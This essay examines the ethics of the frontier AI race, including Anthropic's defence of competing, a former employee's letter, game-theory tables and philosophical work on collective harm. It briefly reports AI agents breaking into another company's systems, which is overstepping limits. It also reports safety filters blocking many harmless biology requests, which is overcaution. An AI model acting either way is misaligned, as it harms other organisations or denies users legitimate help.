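Anthropic also hopes to influence the law. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and calls for the government to have the power to block the release of models. A frontier developer often learns about a danger before anyone else, and lawmakers have reason to believe a company that asks them to restrict its own products. They have less reason to believe it when the rules it drafts would also override stricter ones, as critics said Anthropic's leaked bill would.

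The argument for competing doesn't require Anthropic to be in first place. Amodei told Calvin that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" at the frontier, but a note to his November essay says they still work to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Calvin had objected to a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. Leading also speeds up other developers, so if a close second could exert most of the same influence, Anthropic would need another justification for trying to be first.

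### The same reasons at OpenAI and xAI

This defence predates Anthropic. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he therefore thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December. Its 2018 charter stated that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating for safety and good policy alone would not be enough.

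Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to emphasize safety more. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed the call for a pause in March 2023 and launched xAI that July. He said at the launch that he would pause superintelligence development if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way.

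These founders may all have been sincere, but they cannot all have been right that theirs was the company most worth trusting. Each new company also gave the existing ones another competitor. In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a general version of this problem, which they called the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose ten well-meaning groups each estimate whether starting an AI company would make the world safer, and any of them can start one alone. Even if the true answer is no, the group that makes the most optimistic mistake will go ahead. The founders of an AI company should therefore trust their favourable estimate less when other thoughtful people have looked at the same facts and stayed out.

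OpenAI's charter contained an unusual safeguard against this kind of bias. The company promised to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A company that competes only because it distrusts its rivals should welcome such a clause. But OpenAI also judges whether a rival shares its values, so it can always find a reason to keep competing.

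### George the chemist

In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, a chemist named George can take a job in weapons research that a keener man would otherwise fill. His choice is a small version of Amodei's. Williams made the case for accepting as strong as he could. George's poor health limits the work he can do. His wife has to go out to work, which strains the family because they have small children, and she sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. The older colleague who found George the job dislikes the research too, and is recommending George partly because he is alarmed by the other candidate's zeal.

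A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their outcomes, concludes that George should take the job and that the choice is easy. The laboratory exists either way, but if George accepts, his family is better off and the weapons advance more slowly than if he refuses. The only drawback of accepting is his own distress, which is small by comparison. A consequentialist may even regard the distress as a mistake, since George would be feeling guilty for doing the right thing.

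Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. If George has to answer for whatever he fails to prevent, then what he must do with his own life depends on the zealous rival's plans. George has built his life around commitments that include opposing such weapons, and the consequentialist asks him to drop that opposition as soon as someone else's behaviour changes the calculation. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and deepest convictions. A consequentialist can reply that the people the weapons might kill have more at stake than George does.

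Williams's point about integrity has little force against Anthropic's founders, who wanted to work on AI and believe it can do great good. It applies better to an employee who dreads the technology and works on it only because someone keener would otherwise have the job. The comparison also understates the company's case, because a company may change how its competitors behave, while George, the chemist in Williams's example, can only slow his own research.

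In other respects, George has a much better excuse. He fills the only vacancy and so keeps the zealot out, but Anthropic's founders did not take anyone's place. OpenAI hired other researchers and carried on, so there was one more frontier developer. (How much an extra developer changes the outcome depends on how replaceable developers are.) George also does good by working slowly. The argument for hiring him would look much weaker if he developed better weapons than his rival would have, in order to earn his colleagues' respect and teach them caution. On Amodei's account, Anthropic has to do something like that, because it has the most influence when its models are among the best.

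Williams also stipulates that the rival is more zealous and that the laboratory will continue. A company has to judge such things for itself, and it has much to gain from judging its rivals harshly.

### Zarkesh's letter

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) explains how such a judgment could go wrong even among people with good motives. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and then led a team that built research infrastructure. He left about three months before he published the letter on 26 November, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

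He doesn't accuse his former colleagues of cynicism. He believes that the company selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he thinks the trouble starts with this altruism, because people who believe their company will do more good than its competitors can see keeping it ahead as an altruistic act. They then find it easier to justify compromises on safety that help the company stay ahead, and they require a very strong case for any decision that might let it fall behind.

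Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first, its leaders were unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. Later they aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually they came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement. He says that Anthropic's safety policies weakened as well. His examples are the dropped commitment to pause and a decision, later reversed, to end an option under which Anthropic stores no copy of business customers' data.

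The same belief gives Anthropic's staff a motive to think badly of competitors. The company justifies its speed largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead, and staff would lose much of that justification if they came to see OpenAI as reasonably responsible. Zarkesh found that this affected him too. As he saw competitors come to share Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the thought that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse. He did not recognise how far he had been rationalising until he had left.

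He thinks this distrust does practical damage. Companies that want to slow down together must agree on what to measure, and each measure will favour some of them. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed using it to track the pace of progress. Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch", though he concedes that the measure may favour OpenAI and is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. He fears that Anthropic will always find a respectable objection to any agreement that weakens its position. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) also reports his argument that Anthropic's example loses much of its influence if its rivals do not trust it.

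Zarkesh writes that the company set important precedents for safety and transparency, published valuable research, worked with politicians on regulation and did an enormous amount to raise awareness of AI's risks. He praises its decisions to let in outside evaluators, delay its next training run and move many researchers from capabilities to safety. He also thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to do good. But he concludes that it has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers models to distill, which means training their own models on its models' outputs. He is even more concerned that its hawkish attitude to competitors and to China has hampered cooperation.

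A reply can be drawn from Amodei's own writings. He told Calvin that Anthropic puts considerable effort into cracking down on distillation. His plan for pacing depends on cooperation among companies and includes talks with China. In November he welcomed the White House's new hotline with Beijing. He would also have evaluators check that companies keep their commitments, which would reduce the need for trust. Zarkesh answers that evaluators will still meet ambiguous cases, where each company has to believe the others are trying to respect the spirit of the agreement.

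A belief can be true even if the person who holds it has a motive to believe it. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's staff could find that alarming without being biased. Zarkesh's argument gives outsiders a reason to discount Anthropic's opinion of its rivals, and employees a reason to ask what evidence would change their minds, but it does not establish that the opinion is wrong. The argument applies equally to OpenAI and xAI, whose founders also began by distrusting whoever was ahead.

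### What would have to be true

The defence first requires Anthropic to be more careful than the companies that would lead without it. The delay to Mythos and the company's filters against biological misuse are evidence that it is. Amodei says the filters block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. Mowshowitz accepts that such choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. But the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Anthropic does not appear to have many more safety staff than its rivals, and that it had recently refused to let a British government agency test its latest model. The record suggests that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals in some respects, though it is unclear by how much.

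A careful developer's good influence must also outweigh the speed it adds. Amodei and Zarkesh agree that both effects are real, but neither has measured them. The balance probably depends on whether rivals copy Anthropic's demanding practices or only its easy ones. This can now be tested, because Anthropic has begun to slow down by itself. Infobae observed in September that the only thing the company had promised to do on its own was let others monitor it, and that any slowing depended on other people. Anthropic has since adopted a training delay and other measures, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). If rivals respond with comparable delays, that will be much stronger evidence for the race to the top than the publication of safety policies. If they use the time to catch up, Amodei will have less reason to claim that setting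 an example is enough.

Finally, careful development has to be capable of producing a safe result. If nobody can control what is being built, having the most careful company build it would help little. Some critics claim that Anthropic's plan ends with people handing power to AI, whereas Mowshowitz thinks the company has no plan for avoiding that outcome. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Amodei, in a public reply in late November, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. A day earlier, by the newspaper's dating, he had acknowledged that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself. He did not say where the limits should be.

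Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Olson doubts this and calls the company's reasoning circular and unfalsifiable, because if advancing more cautiously is always the more dangerous choice, nothing could make it stop. Anthropic could answer her by saying in advance which test results or incidents would lead it to halt, and by letting outsiders check for them. The commitment to pause that it dropped in February was closer to such a rule, and Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The embedded evaluators can check some of the facts, but as he describes their role, they verify and report, and the company still decides whether to stop.

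## The views that place the fault or the harm elsewhere

Amodei and his accusers both think the race is dangerous and that a company needs a justification for joining it. Other people reject one of these assumptions. Some blame the conditions under which the companies compete, and think the remedy is better rules. Others think the danger is exaggerated, or that talk of it distracts from harms AI companies are already causing.

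### Why each company races

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either pace their work or race. The points below are invented and represent how much each company likes an outcome, counting profit, influence and safety together.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 5 |
| **A races** | A 5, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 5 rather than 4 if B paces and 2 rather than 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 4 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the developers' situation in July. Replacing A's chief executive would not change A's choice unless the new one valued the outcomes differently.

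An unenforced promise to pace would not help, because each company would gain a point by breaking it, but a law could. If the government fined a company 2 points for racing, racing alone would be worth 3 points and racing together 0, so each company would do better to pace whatever the other did. (Public criticism might work like a fine if it did a racing company enough harm.) Neither company would pay the fine, and both would be better off than without the law. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law while declining to pace until it passes.

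Now suppose there is no fine, but racing alone is worth only 3 points because the leader fears an accident with a system it has barely tested. If B paces, A prefers to pace too, for 4 points instead of 3. If B races, A still prefers to race, for 2 points instead of 1. This is an assurance game, and with these numbers A should pace if it thinks B is more likely to pace than to race. Each company now lacks assurance, meaning evidence that the other has really slowed down.

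Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argues in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Time, 2023) that the usual picture of an arms race is wrong. She points out that a country can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. In the table, a lone racer gets 5 only if it keeps control of what it builds. If it has a 40% chance of losing control and getting nothing, racing alone is worth 3 (60% of 5), and the dilemma turns into the assurance game.

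Grace compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them reasons that if he sprints, the ice may break and drown everybody, but Bob might sprint anyway, and he would be more careful than Bob. Whether he should sprint depends on facts that the simple table omits, such as how much safer a slower pace is, how bad it is to come second, and how much danger each extra runner adds. In some cases, even a selfish person should walk. A company that says it has no choice but to race may therefore have misjudged its own interests.

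Grace also notes that what is good for the racers may not be good for everyone else. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors may care a great deal, and talk of an arms race makes their ambitions sound like necessities. The table likewise counts only the companies' points. It can explain why a company races, but whether that excuses the company depends on how much it would lose by stopping and how much it endangers others.

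### Shared duties to reform

Even if the situation is at fault, somebody has to change it. Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, considered who should do so in the case of sweatshops. Young (2005), *Responsibility and Global Justice* (full version published in 2006), describes girls of 13 or 14 who sew clothes for 10 to 16 hours a day in factories that the famous brands rarely own. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners say they cannot afford better ventilation because competitors would undercut them, and the exporters above them say the brands put them under pressure.

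Young thinks these excuses are often partly true. The usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the *liability model*, is to identify particular people who knowingly and voluntarily caused a harm. She still applies it to managers who break labour laws and thugs who beat workers. But she thinks it cannot deal with what she calls structural injustice, in which many people pursue their own aims under accepted rules and together put a large group at risk of domination or deprivation.

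For this she adds a *social connection model*, under which everyone whose actions contribute to the injustice shares a responsibility to help end it. It differs from the liability model in five ways:

- Finding one party guilty does not clear the others.
- People have to question conditions that they usually accept as normal, such as the pressure to cut prices.
- The aim is mainly to change what happens next, rather than to punish or compensate for what has happened.
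- Each contributor is personally responsible for part of the outcome, though nobody can say exactly which part.
- People can meet the responsibility only by acting together, often through politics.

More powerful contributors have greater responsibility. Young also had a practical reason for not assigning blame. People who feel accused tend to look for someone else to accuse, which is easy when others really did contribute.

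Young's model would give duties in the AI race to chipmakers, investors, large customers and governments as well as to developers. A company such as Google would have greater duties than most because it has more influence over the rules. But her reasons for setting blame aside are weaker here than in the clothing trade, because there are only a few frontier developers and their decisions are far easier to trace than those of thousands of subcontractors. Anthropic has also just sold shares to the public, so it is not in the financial position of a small factory near bankruptcy.

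Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli raise a more general objection in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review of Young's posthumous 2011 book. If responsibility is only forward-looking, a company that ignores its duty for ten years owes no more at the end than one that did its part, so it has little reason to act now. They also doubt that blame discourages people from acting. They think campaigners helped to mobilise ordinary shoppers by publicly blaming Nike for sweatshops. A reasonable combination of the two positions is that developers share a duty to reform the race and deserve blame if they neglect it. Young could accept this, since she meant her model to supplement the liability model.

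### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In a letter signed in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies also attributed the problem to competition. They did not accuse any company, but wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

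The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some added comments. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* quotes one from Shantanu Jain of OpenAI that sums up the table. He wrote that it is in the interest of each company and country to go as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off going slower. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wrote on the letter's website that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

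Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so it is not surprising that the letter is gentle on the companies, though it may still be right about the pressure they face.

Among the signatories, that pressure is a better excuse for a junior engineer at Google, who cannot slow the company down, than for Amodei, who can slow Anthropic down. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI show that competition makes it expensive, but not impossible, for a company to slow down alone.

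### The obstacle of competition law

Companies that agree to slow AI development together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements among competitors to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pact to stop developing new models could look much like an agreement to limit output.

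Even a court that did weigh benefits against harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risk more sympathetically, but few companies would want to spend years in litigation to find out. He adds that the firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that would make any pact work would also prove that competitors had made a deal.

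On 18 September, four paying users of AI models sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. They claim that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other companies publicly agreed with him, and they cite the July letter as an earlier step (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The suit may well fail, because praising an essay is very different from making the binding pact that Felstead describes, but it shows that the legal risk is real. The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

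Competition law restricts agreements between companies, so a company is free to slow down by itself, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption to begin its safety work. Felstead adds that if a statute required developers to stop when their models reached certain danger levels, most of the legal problem would disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation. Competition law is therefore a good excuse for not signing a pact, but a poor one for failing to act alone or to support a law that would bind everyone.

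### Companies as makers of the rules

AI companies help create the situation they work in, though people who blame that situation often describe it as beyond anyone's control. The companies lobby legislators, circulate draft bills and tell the public what is possible. Karpf writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race he complains about. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. A company that helps defeat or weaken a rule can hardly excuse its conduct afterwards by saying that no rule required it to stop.

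How much this objection counts against a company depends on what it has asked for. Amodei now wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days on its own, with an exception for safety and security work. A company that wanted to slow down but feared being left behind would act this way, but a company that expected Congress to do nothing might make the same offer for show. Outsiders can best tell the difference by watching how hard Anthropic lobbies for the longer wait and whether it accepts a strict version when one is proposed.

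### The charge of fear-mongering

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former top AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and says it wants regulation to sideline its competitors. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments, according to Daily Sabah. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax. If they are right, the race is mostly ordinary competition, which usually benefits customers. A company that scared people for its own advantage would be doing wrong, and would be easy to identify.

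*Regulatory capture* is the bending of regulation to serve an industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* gives the example of makers of new drugs who design an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell generic versions. Sacks claims that Anthropic is lobbying for something similar. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports that he says the company wants strict rules for any model whose training takes at least 10²⁵ calculations. The leading models take around 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. The threshold would therefore cover much smaller models, and perhaps start-ups that merely adapt one, which can least afford the cost of complying.

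If Anthropic did ask for that threshold, this is a serious objection to it. But the European Union's AI Act also uses this number to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Legislators who agreed with Sacks could raise the threshold and keep the rest of the bill, which would spare the start-ups and still bind Anthropic.

The warnings could be marketing even if the danger is real. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, said in June that the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its training delay made headlines, eleven days after they began trading. Tech Trenches, which reports the rise, cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress and reduce its revenue, but companies list almost every conceivable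 risk in such documents. Neither the share rise nor the prospectus warning is therefore strong evidence about Anthropic's motives.

A bad motive wouldn't make the warnings false, but it would be a reason to consult people who don't share it. Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, and nearly half thought that human-level AI, if built, would carry at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Such estimates are little more than educated guesses, but most of these researchers had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price. Some signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement distrust Anthropic as much as Sacks does and fear AI more than Amodei does. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which somewhat embarrassed OpenAI.

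Sacks may turn out to be right that the danger is small. Even then, Anthropic could not use his view to defend its past conduct, because it built the systems while believing the danger was large.

### The priority of present harms

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the real dangers are already present in lost jobs, wider surveillance and the growing concentration of power. The DAIR Institute, a research group founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, made a similar argument in March 2023 in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. DAIR (2023) objected that the letter warned of imaginary "powerful digital minds" while leaving out exploited workers, the taking of data without consent and the spread of synthetic media. It also argued that describing AI as though it had a mind of its own hides the accountability of its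 builders. It wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and wanted artists, gig workers and the people who filter disturbing output to have a say.

DAIR rejects the claim that companies are trapped, and describes the race as a set of decisions they make for profit. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, another critical research group, says that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future". The institute lists faulty predictive policing and racially biased facial recognition among her examples of present threats.

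Blame is often easier to assign for present harms. Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate libraries, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. The authors did not have to work out whether OpenAI would have copied their books if Anthropic had not. But other present harms, such as job losses, the concentration of power and the loss of trust in what people read, come from several developers and their many customers. Critics who focus on the present therefore face some of the same difficulties about shared responsibility.

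Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that discussion of existential risk was once again drawing attention away from present dangers, including military AI systems that already help to kill people. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether this happens among the public in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not measure how legislators or journalists spend their limited time, so Shoker may still be right about them.

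Some remedies would serve both causes. DAIR agreed with the 2023 letter's proposal for watermarks that identify synthetic media, and rules that open companies to outside inspection could expose mistreated workers as well as dangerous models. DAIR's description of powerful AI as imaginary is less convincing now that agents find and exploit software flaws on their own. But its complaints about data and labour did not depend on AI being weak, and a developer can be to blame for those harms as well as for its part in the race.

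## Whether one company's part in the race makes a difference

Most defences of a frontier developer rely partly on the claim that the race would go on without it. The *replaceability argument* is that a company does no harm by taking part, because another would take its place. A company can also argue that its contribution is too small to matter. Philosophers have debated both excuses since the 1970s, mostly using examples about voters, shoppers and drivers. Only some of their answers apply when the participants are a few very large companies.

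### Bandits, torturers and drivers

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. (Bernard Williams's chemist George is in the same position.) Glover judged actions largely by their consequences, so he could not simply dismiss this excuse, but he pointed out that refusing can have side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse.

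Glover had less patience with the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells a case in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they feel qualms, so each bandit takes only one bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one. Yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answered with a *principle of divisibility*, which holds that if it takes a hundred similar acts to do a noticeable harm, each person who commits one has done a hundredth of that harm.

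Derek Parfit gave a grimmer version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each used to cause one victim severe pain by turning a dial a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns every victim's dial by one notch, a change too small for anyone to feel. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself. For the same reason, he thought two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment both act wrongly, even if either shot alone would have killed him.

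AI developers resemble the gunmen more than the torturers. Two hasty companies might each be enough to make a third hurry, just as either bullet was enough to kill. Training a frontier model is also very expensive and rivals notice the result, so discussing its effects doesn't require a theory of imperceptible harm. The torturers are a better comparison for the loss of trust that millions of pieces of machine-written text may cause.

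Parfit also had to say who belongs to the guilty group, since otherwise an innocent bystander could be counted along with the two gunmen. He chose the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In AI, the smallest such group might be the Dutch company ASML alone, because it makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. Read literally, the rule would then clear every developer of blame. It therefore needs a further condition, such as that the group's members are the ones doing something dangerous.

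Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reached a more lenient conclusion about small contributors in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He asked whether it is wrong to take a petrol-guzzling car for a Sunday drive for fun, when such driving contributes to global warming. He considered many moral principles and found none that clearly forbids it, since one drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any flood or heatwave. He contrasted the driver with someone who joins five people already pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, when three would be enough. The sixth person's push isn't necessary either, but he still counted it as a cause because it is unusual and the person means to do harm.

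The motorist's excuse applies only partly to developers. They don't mean to do harm, but training a frontier model is far more unusual than going for a drive. Sinnott-Armstrong thought the driver's real duty was to press governments to act on climate change. That advice fits frontier developers better than the excuse does, because they have much more influence over governments than a motorist has.

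### Small chances of large effects

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that people who care only about consequences can condemn most small contributions without appealing to sets of acts. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. A customer who buys one chicken probably has no effect on the farm, but she has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so her expected effect is an order for one more chicken.

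Kagan's reasoning fits AI companies well, because their rivals often react to particular events. Suppose Google will skip a month of safety tests only if a competitor announces a model that beats its own. If Anthropic's next announcement has a one in five chance of leading Google to skip the tests, Anthropic should count a fifth of the resulting damage as expected harm from announcing, even if Google turns out not to react.

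Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, replied to Kagan later in 2011. She calls the difficulty the Problem of Collective Harm and thinks expected effects do not solve it. Richard Yetter Chappell's blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses one of her doubts. A shopper may know enough about the supply chain, for example that the shop throws away unsold chickens every week, to be confident that her purchase is nowhere near a threshold. The average effect of a purchase then overstates the effect of hers.

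This objection matters more when there are only a few companies and they watch one another closely. If OpenAI has already announced a better model and Google has skipped its tests in response, a second announcement from Anthropic adds little. But if Google is waiting to see what Anthropic does, the announcement could have a much larger effect than average. A company using Kagan's method therefore has to consider what its rivals are about to do, which frontier developers can often guess well.

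Kagan also denied that Parfit's harmless torturers were possible. He argued that if no notch ever changed how a victim felt, the last notch would feel the same as the first. Nefsky thinks this overlooks vagueness, since a man who loses all his hair becomes bald even though no single hair makes the difference. *What Is the Point of Helping?* supports her view and calls Kagan's approach untenable. Chappell defends it in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), arguing that either many contributions each make a small difference or a few trigger large changes. This dispute matters little for frontier developers, because their individual contributions are clearly perceptible.

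Nefsky's later work is more useful to critics. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. The act helps as long as the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. On this view, if Anthropic delayed its next training run, the delay could help bring about a general slowdown, even if nobody could ever say that the slowdown depended on it. The delay could not help if a general slowdown were already impossible for other reasons.

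### Three developers and ten points of risk

To compare these ideas, suppose three equally careful companies, A, B and C, are building powerful AI, and the risk of human extinction depends on how many of them race.

| Companies racing | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Any one | 6% |
| Any two | 9% |
| All three | 10% |

If A alone withdrew, the risk would fall from 10% to 9%, so A's *marginal contribution* is one percentage point. The same is true of B and C. Their marginal contributions add up to three points, although the three companies together produce ten. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would not remove the other seven points, even though all seven would disappear if the companies stopped together.

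One point out of ten still means 80 million expected deaths, even if it sounds minor. Glover warns about this in his paper. Pomona College's lecture notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) list among his main ideas "size illusions", in which a large harm can look trivial next to an even larger one.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way of dividing up the whole ten points. Imagine that the companies join the race one at a time in a random order. A adds six points if it comes first, three if it comes second and one if it comes last. Each position is equally likely, so A's average contribution is (6 + 3 + 1) / 3, or 3.33 points. B and C get the same, and the shares add up to ten. For any number of companies n, the formula is:

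Share of A = the sum, over every group S that excludes A, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with A) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of companies in group S, v(S) is the risk that the group produces by itself, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of S join before A, and the second is the risk that A then adds. A company that adds nothing to any group gets a share of zero, and companies that contribute equally get equal shares.

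The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a bill, for instance if the three companies had to pay for safety research, but it can mislead a company that is deciding what to do. Parfit illustrated the problem with such shares in another example. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. If I join three others, my equal share is 25 lives. But a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people elsewhere by myself. If I compare 25 with 10, I will stay, and the ten will die even though the miners would have been saved without me.

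A company should therefore look at its marginal contribution when it decides alone, and at the joint contribution when it decides with others. If A and B both withdrew, the risk would fall from 10% to 6%. That drop of four percentage points is twice the sum of their apparent individual contributions, which gives them a good reason to make an agreement.

### When another company would step in

Suppose a fourth company, D, would take A's place if A withdrew. If D is as careful as A, the risk is 10% whether or not A races. If D is less careful, and the risk from B, C and D together is 12%, A's withdrawal would add two percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths. In that case, A does good by racing. This is the simplest version of Amodei's defence of competing.

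But A can rarely be sure that D will appear. If the probability is p, the expected risk after A leaves is 9 + 3p per cent, which is higher than 10% only if p is greater than one third. So a company that relies on this defence has to show both that a replacement is likely and that it would be careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of these programmes could have paid for a frontier model, so the survey is weak evidence that any of them could quickly replace a leading company.

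The answer also depends on when a company leaves. Anthropic's founding added a competitor to the race, but if the company closed today, its rivals would hire many of its researchers and probably take over its computing contracts. A founder could therefore have been wrong to enter the race and still have little reason to leave now.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to take part in a harm even when someone else would certainly take one's place. Katz argues that buying a product can help cause a harm that was going to happen anyway, but admits that this doesn't explain why the purchase would be wrong. Chappell, in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), thinks that if everyone else is certain to bring about a harm whatever one person does, that person's refusal to join in would be pointless, and the fault lies with the others.

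Chappell's reasoning would excuse a developer only if its rivals were determined to race whatever happened. Amodei and Altman both say they want the industry to slow down together. If they are sincere, neither can cite the other as such a rival. Chinese developers or Meta may be, but a company would need to show that, and also that they are close enough behind to make slowing down pointless.

### A model of how rivals cut corners

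The numbers in the three-company example are assumed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the risk follows from the teams' own choices. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

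A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

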